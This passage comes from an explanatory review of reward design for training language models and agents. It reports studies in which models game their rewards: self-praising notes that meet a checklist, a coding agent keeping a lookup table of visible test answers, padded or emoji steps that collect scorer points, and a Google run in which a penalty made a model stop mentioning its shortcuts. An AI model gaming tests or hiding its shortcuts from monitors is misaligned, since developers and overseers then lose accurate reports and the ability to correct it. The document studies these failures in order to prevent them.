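After these dates, the total score kept climbing while the plain checklist score levelled off or fell. The gap between the two scores is the bonus, at most 0.5, so the separate benchmarks are better evidence of lost quality. Self-praise did the most damage. The model began ending its answers with a note that they met every requirement, and it finished 8.0 points below its untrained score on instructions and 6.7 points below on health. With the other two features, the model still improved slightly on health questions, but less than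 it would have without the bonus.

Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how often each feature occurred in good answers early in training. Friendly closings were about as common in good health answers as in bad ones, so training on good answers did nothing to discourage them. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so the reward for quality discouraged it at first. This may also be why self-praise was so harmful once it took hold, although six runs are a small sample for such a pattern.

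Once the model had found a feature, that feature usually spread quickly. In the health run with rewarded words, the shortcut went from 20% to 60% of top-scoring answers in 18 steps. The fixed format spread much more slowly. The model also produced that format on request in only 66% of trials, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

A bonus of half the scale is a very large flaw, and a real judge's preferences are likely to be smaller and more mixed. With a bonus of 0.3, hacking still emerged in the health run with rewarded words, but at step 133 instead of 91. The experiment also tested single written answers, not agents that use tools. It shows that a model can find and exploit such a preference within a few hundred steps, but it doesn't measure how often real checklists contain one.

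### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Wang and colleagues also used these runs to test detectors, since they knew when the hacking began. Their detector is a language model agent that reads the training log afterwards. It sees the prompts, answers, checklists and total scores, but not how each total splits into quality and bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs at different training steps, and narrows down when the hacking began.

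Across the six runs, the best version missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps. Of these, 82 came from the fixed format, which emerged so gradually that its reference date is a range, from step 301 to step 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 198 steps with the same model and by 269 to 420 with three Claude models. A simpler monitor that judged a sample of training steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in any single answer, and the warning sign is its steady increase in frequency.

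The detector was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying its cause. In the health run, one version located the start of the self-praise to within a step but described it as a formatting template. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the detector raises false alarms. A developer would need to know that before relying on it to stop a training run.

### Items that all pass while the whole fails

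A checklist can also be accurate on every item and still reward work that is useless as a whole. Suppose an agent writes a shop's checkout program, and the checklist has four items: read the price, take off a 10% discount, deduct a gift card, and print a receipt. For an item priced at 100, the program correctly gives 90 with only the discount and 80 with only a gift card of 20. All four tests pass, so the score is 1.0. But the program starts each calculation from the original price, so a customer who uses the discount and then the gift card pays 80 instead of 70.

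*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of failure in coding agents that repeatedly revise a program to pass more tests. It shows what happens when the share of passed feature tests decides which version of the program is kept. The study involved no training, so it cannot show how a checklist reward changes a model's habits.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. The *gap* is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. For every task, a reference program passes both sets, so a gap of zero is possible.

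Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on almost every task. One database program had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these parts could not pass information to each other. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so each counts for about 9 percentage points, but the gap between visible and hidden results also appears on larger test sets. For Claude Code, the gap averaged 43 to 48 points under each of three ways of organising the search for better versions.

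The gap grows with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size poorly predicts the gap on any single task. They attribute the trend to interactions between features, whose possible number grows much faster than the number of features, while the number of visible tests mostly grows in step with the number of features.

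Further search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. The gap stayed above zero in typical runs and often widened in the worst ones. In one attempt at a C compiler, an agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

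An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found a clearer trend. Agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of each piece alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100.

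Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. Deliberate tricks like the table were rare, and most gaps came from programs whose parts did not work together, which an agent can produce in an honest attempt at a hard task. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. That is a real defect, but it cannot have come from gaming SpecBench's tests, because they were never used in the compiler's development.

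Harder visible tests help show whether agents lacked the incentive or the ability to build a working whole. When the researchers added tests that combine features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent there had the ability but had lacked the incentive. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not yet do the work, a problem that a better checklist cannot fix.

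## The case for rewarding only the final result

The most direct way to stop an agent from gaming step rewards is to offer none. In the earlier search example, the agent would then earn nothing for sixteen searches without an answer, and repeating or padding its steps wouldn't help. But step rewards also guide the agent on long tasks, so supporters of outcome rewards have to show both that step rewards are risky and that an agent can learn such tasks without them.

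### DeepSeek's reasons

The best-known defence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. The lines of a formal proof are easy to separate, but a model that thinks aloud may drop an idea and return to it pages later. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since a model's labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

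Guo and colleagues found PRMs good at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search. In large-scale training, however, the benefits were small compared with the extra computation. They add that their failure does not show the method cannot work. They give no figures for the attempt, so this is an experienced developer's judgment rather than a measured comparison.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, worked on mathematics, competition programming and logic problems. A program compared its answers with known ones or ran its code against test cases, and a second reward of equal weight was for correct format. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the end,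 an attempt could run to 65,536 tokens, so a single final score can teach a model to reason at length.

R1 could not use tools, though, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. DeepSeek's reasons for rewarding only the final result apply unevenly to agents. An agent's tool calls and turns are easy to separate, so defining a step is much less difficult. Judging a step is easier when a program can check it, for example by running a test, but it is still hard to tell whether a search was worth making.

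Learned scorers in general are vulnerable to reward hacking, and on reasoning tasks DeepSeek avoided using them for final answers as well as for reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues did use a learned preference reward for general requests, but they found that longer training on it could lead to hacking, so they limited it to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage. For helpfulness, that reward scored only the final summary, not the reasoning. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports rewards that a program can check at least as strongly as it supports rewarding only the result. It is weak evidence against a milestone reward that a program computes from the state of a database.

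DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of its reasoning that was in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has a different reason for caution, which concerns a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose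 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number that the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from scoring, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

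A model that stops mentioning its shortcuts is harder to supervise. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning can catch reward hacking in coding tasks far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs.

This is a good argument against step rewards that score what the model writes while it thinks. A PRM that grades lines of reasoning has the same weakness, because the model can change the text without changing what it does. The argument does not apply to rewards for tool calls or milestones, because a program can compute those without reading the reasoning. The model in Google's run also took more shortcuts as training went on, so the rest of its reward evidently did not discourage them enough.

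### The step signal inside GRPO

Even with an outcome reward, plain GRPO can give different steps of an attempt different credit or blame. Sullivan and Koller (2025) show in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several attempts in a group begin with the same text, GRPO in effect scores the shared opening by the average result of the attempts that contain it.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to find out why a customer's payment failed. Three begin by opening the payment log, and two of those succeed. The fourth begins with a web search and fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Opening the log receives a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the web search receives −1. Training therefore favours opening the log, even though one attempt that began that way failed.

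A developer would get the same total by giving that opening a step reward of 0.67, the success rate of the three attempts that contain it. The opening's advantage would then be (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.33 in each attempt, which adds up to 1 across the three.

The proof extends this sum to whole attempts. GRPO adds up a contribution from every token, based on the token's probability and its attempt's advantage. When two attempts start with the same text, the model gives each token in that shared text the same probability in both. Only the advantages differ, and replacing each of them with their average leaves the sum unchanged. Repeating this for every shared stretch turns ordinary GRPO into a method with step rewards, each an average of final results.

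Sullivan and Koller make two assumptions. The first is that every token in the group carries equal weight. If each attempt carried equal weight instead, a token in a short attempt would count for more than the same token in a long one. The second is that the model makes only one update per batch of attempts, so GRPO's limit on large changes never takes effect.

These implicit scores resemble the PRM labels that developers estimate from sampled continuations, but there is no separate scorer for the agent to game. A step shared by several attempts gets a higher score only if those attempts end better.

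To see how often attempts overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Shared openings produced such scores in all but 12 of the 6,700 groups of six attempts (99.8%) and in all 1,100 groups of 36. A few shared words were enough for a group to count, so these figures don't show that the attempts overlapped much, but the shared stretches grew longer as the model improved.

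Sullivan and Koller did not test agents that use tools, whose attempts probably share a much shorter identical opening relative to the whole task. Once two attempts diverge, each later step gets the final score of its own attempt, however useful the step was. If an agent words its first search differently each time, the implicit signal ends there, with dozens of turns left.

The implicit scores can also be misleading. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six attempts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so training discourages it even though it led to the best attempt. The penalty is also tripled because three attempts contain the opening. Their remedy divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it, which removes the tripling but not the penalty. They tested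 it on two small models in two settings each, and it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in three of the four comparisons with ordinary GRPO.

### Exploring until some attempts succeed

The implicit signal disappears when every attempt in a group fails, which is where step rewards look most attractive. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, reply that developers often bring the problem on themselves by making too few attempts at each task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure is

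P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Pu and colleagues work this out for a task that the model solves 5% of the time. The other two rows below apply the same formula to harder tasks.

| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups with 8 attempts | Useful groups with 32 attempts | Attempts needed for 80% useful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 161 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1,609 |

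When an agent succeeds 5% of the time, quadrupling the number of attempts turns a task that usually gives no learning signal into one that usually does, without any change to the reward. At 0.1%, the same approach takes too much compute to be practical if each attempt needs dozens of turns, and at zero it cannot work.

Pu and colleagues tested the idea on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated everyday apps. The agent, a Qwen3-14B model, earned 1 if the final state of the apps passed every test and 0 otherwise. It trained on only 90 tasks, attempting each one 32 times in each of 90 training steps, or about 259,000 attempts in all. The researchers kept the hardest tasks, which some earlier projects had dropped as harmful to training.

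A model trained repeatedly on the same few tasks can settle into a narrow set of habits and stop exploring. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also made only one update per batch, so the model never learned from attempts by an older version of itself, and gave equal weight to every token the model wrote.

Success on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5% with the 50 turns allowed in training, and to 83.2% with 100. Within about ten training steps, every group of attempts included at least one success. With 100 turns, the untrained model solved 58.9% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Training therefore probably did more than make its occasional successes reliable, though four tries are too few to show everything a model can do.

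The researchers then retrained the model with one part of the method changed at a time.

| Change | Points lost on the standard test tasks |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the starting model | 7.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 6.0 |
| Equal weight for each attempt instead of each token | 5.4 |
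| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 1.8 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller ones could be noise. The run with 8 attempts per task had only a quarter of the total practice, which may explain part of its loss.

Pu and colleagues take the last row as evidence that partial credit only makes up for too little exploration. That is reasonable for this benchmark, but their partial credit scores the finished result, not the steps along the way. The experiment shows that an outcome reward can be enough on a long task, but not how step rewards would have done under the same conditions. AgentEvolver, an earlier AppWorld agent whose training included step-level judges, completed only 48.7% of the tasks, but it started from an older model.

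The result also depends on the model's initial skill. Qwen3-14B could already complete more than a fifth of the standard test tasks before this training. The small model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments almost always failed, so wide exploration would have needed much more compute. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into the same limit when they first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Those models made no meaningful progress on AIME and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Another 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, learned from the training and reached 22.3%, so prior skill probably matters as well as size.

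The approach worked on software repair too. A Qwen3.5-9B model went from fixing 31.3% to 47.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with 16 attempts per task because each one required more resources. Here, Pu and colleagues changed the reward so that an attempt without a reviewable patch earned −0.2, while a wrong patch earned 0. This still scores the final state, but it works like a small milestone reward. When every attempt in a group fails, it gives the model something to learn from, and it favours submitting any patch at all.

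### Lucky successes and wasted steps

A final score can also reinforce useless actions in a successful attempt, and Pu and colleagues calculate how strong this effect can be. If one attempt in a group of 32 succeeds, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6, while each failure gets −0.18. Every token in the successful attempt is then strongly reinforced, including its mistakes.

Supporters of outcome rewards can answer that, in principle, these rewards don't favor useless steps on average. Suppose an agent makes a search in half of its attempts, and the search has no effect on whether it succeeds. The search is then equally common among successes and failures, so its average advantage over many groups is zero. Training may make the search more common after one group and less common after the next. A reward of 0.1 per search makes it more common after every group where the number of searches varies.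 Training on more attempts therefore reduces the error from an outcome reward but reinforces the error from a faulty step reward.

The averaging takes many attempts, however, and the agent can pick up a habit by chance before then. Rewarding only the final result also gives the agent no reason to drop a useless search, unless wasted steps use up the turn limit or confuse the model.

Agents waste effort even when steps earn no reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, lists "tool-call spamming without behavioral rewards" among the findings from a search agent. It also reports that training on a single score collapsed where training on several rewards did not. These are one practitioner's runs on a small budget, so they show that over-searching can happen without a step reward but not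 how common it is. At a much larger scale, Guo and colleagues also report that R1 still reasons excessively about simple questions.

Dong and colleagues' image model made too few tool calls when trained only on outcomes, so this kind of training does not always lead to more steps. How an agent uses its tools under an outcome reward seems to depend on its initial habits and on which of those habits happen to help.

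The training formula can also add to the waste. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt, then over attempts. In a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens, each token receives a thousandth of the penalty, but in one of 10,000 tokens it receives only a ten-thousandth. Because the penalty per token shrinks as a failed attempt gets longer, an agent can learn to ramble when it is stuck. According to Verma, work on a variant called Dr. GRPO identified and removed this bias. Pu and colleagues worry that the same averaging weakens the credit for long successful attempts in which the agent recovers from its errors. They give every token equal weight, which addresses both problems.

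That correction removes an accidental incentive for length but does not penalize useless calls. A developer who wants fewer calls has to limit or penalize them, as Cursor does with its length penalty, and the reward then depends on the steps again. Such a penalty is much harder to farm than a bonus, because an extra call can only lower the reward unless it improves the result. On hard tasks, though, it carries the same risk as Li and Shi's penalties, since an agent that rarely succeeds can do best by giving up early.

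## The case for changing how step rewards are added up

Rewarding only the final outcome leaves no step rewards to farm, but it also discards any useful information in the step scores. Some researchers keep the scores and argue that the problem is adding them up. In a sum, a step that the scorer correctly marks as poor, at 0.15 out of 1, still adds 0.15 to the total. If that is why models pad, a developer can fix it by changing the formula, without changing the scorer.

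### Rewarding changes in progress

The oldest such formula is potential-based shaping, the remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell for cases like the circling bicycle. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number that estimates how good each situation is, for example how close it is to the goal. For moving from situation s to situation s′, the agent then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 1, as in most language model training, the agent gains whatever the potential gains and loses whatever it loses. Over an attempt that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, … s_N, the extra rewards add up to

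(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the agent loops back to a situation it has already visited, the extra rewards for the loop add up to zero.

Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the positions along the bicycle's route. Each move still carries a 1-point penalty, so a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 4. A round trip, which earned 1 point under the faulty reward, now loses 2. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar fault in a football robot that earns reward for getting the ball, since the reward for touches can outgrow the reward for goals. Assigning a potential to having the ball would take that reward back whenever the robot lost the ball.

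Besides ruling out loops, the formula preserves which action is best, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s). Klassen points out that this equal shift holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows something more about the environment. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once can change which attempts it prefers.

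Developers can write milestones as a potential. In one of the original test environments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag. The agent could not earn the same flag twice because the description of the situation included the flags already collected. Subtracting 0.2 when the household agent puts the potato back follows the same rule, but MileGPO's one-sided credit does not.

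### The end of the attempt and the growing history

The sum of the extra rewards still contains Φ(s_N), the potential of the state where the attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change which policy is best. In its example, an attempt can end in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent gets 110 for ending in the first state and 1,000 for ending in the second, so it learns to prefer the second.

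Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including where it runs out of time. The last step then subtracts all the reward that the rising potential added. An agent with a turn limit needs this correction because its attempts can stop almost anywhere. With Klassen's bicycle, a ride can end only at the goal and the leftover reward is the same for every ride, so the correction is unnecessary.

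The correction prevents plain GRPO from giving the partial credit for failed attempts that developers mostly want from step rewards. With the end potential at zero, the extra rewards in any attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). All the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so they receive the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Four failed attempts that made different amounts of progress end up with equal totals, and the model learns nothing from them. Strict shaping can still speed up methods that estimate a value for each situation, because a good potential already provides much of the estimate.

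Some recent methods therefore give up part of the guarantee. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a program compares the attempt so far with a reference solution and rewards each segment for how much it improves the match, so a detour that leaves the match unchanged earns nothing. The method deliberately keeps the end potential for failed attempts, so they still rank by how far they got. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. When the step rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel and only the score of the complete response is left, which amounts to a second outcome reward from a learned scorer.

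Language models raise another difficulty, because their state includes everything they have written so far. Even a second, identical search puts the agent in a new state with its own potential, so no state ever recurs. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the best actions stay the same even when the potential depends on the whole history, provided that the discount factors match and the end potential is zero. If a developer keeps the end potential, however, the argument about loops no longer protects the reward, because a scorer may raise the potential slightly after each repeated search.

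The damage is limited because an attempt can gain at most 1 from a potential that runs from 0 to 1, however many steps the attempt contains. A developer can also base the potential on something that does recur, such as the share of tests that the code passes. That share falls again when the agent breaks what it has just repaired.

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a proof that the guarantee survives such changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy are updated together. The timing of the changes explains most of the difference. The terms cancel if the number added on reaching a situation equals the number subtracted on leaving it. This holds when a developer updates the potential only between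 attempts, but may not if the same situation is rescored halfway through an attempt.

### A mathematics model that wrote emoji for reward

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024) was the first close study of summed step scores in language models. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to predict the remaining reward. One version of the model earned reward only for right answers, while another also earned a PRM's score for each step.

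Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the competition problems in the MATH test set. Training with a reward for right answers raised this to 30.58%. Adding the PRM's scores to that reward lowered accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the training problems. Gao and colleagues report the result from the first pass because accuracy was even lower after later passes.

The solutions had become much longer and contained many more steps, most of which did nothing. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", without giving the pattern or the formula, and the PRM scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were each a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored an emoji step at 0.20 and the word "nothing" at 0.13. The return for the whole solution was 146.42.

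In these experiments, a right answer was worth 5 and a step at most 1, so six well-scored steps could earn more than solving the problem. The sample must have contained more than 140 steps. Its scores support the case against summing step rewards, since the total kept growing even though the PRM rated the emoji and stray words as poor. They also show a fault in the PRM, which gave the empty steps at the start nearly the maximum score.

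The PRM probably gave those high marks partly because of how the researchers made its training labels. A larger model completed each partial solution eight times, and the step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. A step that announces a formula without giving one rarely stops a capable model from solving the problem, so a "correct" label mostly means that the step did no harm.

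Gao and colleagues also tried a model that scores the whole solution instead of each step. Accuracy stayed at 30.57%, which they attribute to a program already checking the answers.

### Why charging for length did not help

A developer who sees solutions getting longer might penalize length. Gao and colleagues tested that idea, and several others, without any training. They padded a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step in the middle, and repeating the last sentence. A sound reward should never be higher for a padded version than for the original.

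Summing PRM scores gave much higher totals to the versions with nonsense steps and repeated middle steps. Subtracting a constant for every step did not prevent this. Subtracting 0.2 would make a step scored at 0.15 lower the total, but a repeated step scored at 0.9 would still add 0.7. Subtracting 0.9 would remove that gain but would also penalize nearly every real step. A constant works only if padding scores lower than real steps, and a copy of a real step usually does not.

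Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the researchers repeated the last sentence often enough. The total is then an average, and repeating anything that scores above the average pulls it up. If three steps score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98, their average is 0.89. Ten more copies of the last one raise it to 0.96. (An average also invites the opposite exploit, which is to write fewer steps.)

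Another common practice is to rescale the PRM's scores to a standard mean and spread. In full training, this delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes through the problems to 12.36% after five.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two formulas of their own. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero. If p_k is the PRM's score for step k, the step's reward is

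r_k = min(p_k − η, 0)

With η at 0.5, a step the PRM scores at 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step it scores at 0.15 gets −0.35. Adding steps therefore can't raise the total step reward, and each poor step lowers it.

The PRM's mistakes therefore lead to penalties too. Suppose a correct solution contains fifteen sound steps that the PRM wrongly scores at 0.15. The penalties total 5.25 points, more than the 5 points for the right answer, so the solution gets a lower reward than a short wrong one with no low-scoring steps. Li and Shi's penalty-only agents are the extreme case of this. The reward for right answers protects against the problem only while the model finds enough of them.

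The second formula, *Delta*, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step of a solution earns nothing from the PRM, and the one before it keeps its full score. For a solution with K steps, the rewards add up to

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p_K₋₂ − p_K₋₁) + p_K₋₁ = p₁

so the whole solution earns the score of its first step, plus the reward for a right answer. Starting the sum at step k instead leaves p_k. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final result but, unlike under a plain sum, nothing for the scores of the steps that follow it.

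Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. Shaping subtracts the value of the situation before the agent acts, which cannot favour any action because it is the same whatever the agent does next. Once the rewards are added up, Delta leaves the score of the step the model has just written, so training favours steps with high scores. This lets the PRM influence what the model writes, but it loses shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

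The model still has one small incentive to pad. Suppose it can finish now or write a filler step first, with the same chance of a right answer either way. The final step gets no credit from the PRM, while a filler step scored at 0.15 gets 0.15, so training slightly favours writing the filler step. Unlike the incentive when step rewards are summed, this one does not grow with the number of filler steps still to come. Applying Clip and then Delta removes it, because no filler step can earn more than zero after clipping.

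| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
| Right answers and summed PRM scores, first pass | 11.16% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.30% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.68% |
| Right answers, Clip and then Delta | 31.44% |

Both formulas stopped the collapse, but the PRM then added little accuracy. The best version scored 0.86 points higher than the reward for right answers alone, a difference of 43 of the 5,000 test problems. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with up to 7 billion parameters, and across all six the combined formula changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. The gains were a little larger, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled each next word instead of always choosing the most likely one. These gains are useful if the PRM is already available, but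 modest for a method that requires training a second model and running it on every step.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, go further and drop the sum altogether. In their method, PURE, the return at a step is the lowest score from that step to the end of the solution:

G_t = min(r_t, r_t₊₁, … r_n)

Adding a step can leave a minimum unchanged or lower it, but never raise it, so padding cannot pay.

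In a post about the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues note that researchers choosing the best of several finished solutions usually rank them by their lowest PRM step score or by the product of the scores. Training on the sum, they argue, makes the model pursue a different goal. They add that one wrong step makes a mathematical proof wrong, however good the others are. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the fault in the sum a credit assignment bias, because a few high-scoring steps can make up for an incorrect one.

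Existing practice is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared several rules for ranking finished solutions, and the average of the step scores did slightly better than the minimum. The paper kept the minimum anyway, on the ground that a single error invalidates a proof. But ranking finished solutions doesn't train a model to exploit the scorer, so the comparison shows little about which rule would resist gaming during training.

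Standard training programs expect rewards that they can add up. Cheng and colleagues therefore transform the scores so that their sum comes close to the minimum. Each score is multiplied by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls, a version of the softmax function:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / (exp(−r₁ / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T))

The temperature T controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the worst step. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and T is 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the third step gets 99.7% of the weight. It keeps a reward of almost 0.2, the others drop to about 0.001 each, and the sum is 0.20. The first three steps then each have a return of about 0.2, so all three are penalized for the weak one. The last step has a return close to zero, although the strict definition would give it 0.9.

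### What happened under each rule

Cheng and colleagues trained three open models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Their PRM was strong for its time. It had an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, compared with 56.5 for the best earlier model. If a good PRM were enough to prevent gaming, summing its scores should have been fairly safe.

Training on the sum of the step rewards collapsed at training step 25. *Logs of PURE*, the published training records, show drastic changes in every measure by step 30. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. Adding known answers to some of the problems did not prevent the collapse. The same model stayed stable for more than 200 steps when trained on the minimum instead.

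| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Problems with known answers | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5 |
| Right answers only | All | 48.3 |
| PRM scores, minimum | None | 49.3 |
| PRM scores, minimum, plus right answers | One in ten | 53.3 |

The second and third rows are nearly equal, even though the model in the third row was trained without any signal of whether an answer was right. With the PRM, the model also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a test drawn from MATH.

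The last row's lead is less solid. Most of it comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems on which that version scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 45.3 for right answers only, 45.4 for the PRM alone and 46.0 for the combination. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates all three results. But the combination also beat the next best version on the two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

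Results at different temperatures complicate the explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 45.6 at T = 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1.0. At 0.01, the sum is almost exactly the minimum, while at 1.0 the better steps also have considerable weight, so a close approximation of the minimum did no better than a very loose one. These are single runs of 230 steps, but they suggest that keeping the total within bounds may matter more than singling out the worst step.

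### Three kinds of hacking, and a fourth failure

Cheng and colleagues sorted the hacking they saw in training into three kinds. In the first, the model plans but never calculates. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps about which identities it could apply, without putting in any numbers. The PRM scored such thinking steps higher than attempts to solve the problem, and adding up the step scores widened the gap. Gao and colleagues' model did something similar at the start of its long solutions.

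The second kind appeared when the researchers changed the comparison group for step scores. Training then subtracted the other solutions' average score per step once for each step in a solution, which penalised solutions with more steps. The program used blank lines to separate steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines. The whole solution then counted as one step, and the PRM could no longer check the reasoning piece by piece.

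In the third kind, the model writes "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or leaves the response empty, instead of attempting the problem. The PRM scores each step using only that step and the text before it. A polite phrase contains no error, and the PRM cannot detect that nothing will follow. This happened under the minimum at step 270 of the run with PRM scores alone, when the PRM's reward rose while the number of right answers dropped sharply. It happened in every experiment that relied only on the PRM.

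Using the minimum step reward makes padding worthless, but it probably makes this kind of hacking more attractive. Every extra step, including real work, risks a low score, so if the answer itself isn't rewarded, the safest response is a single harmless phrase.

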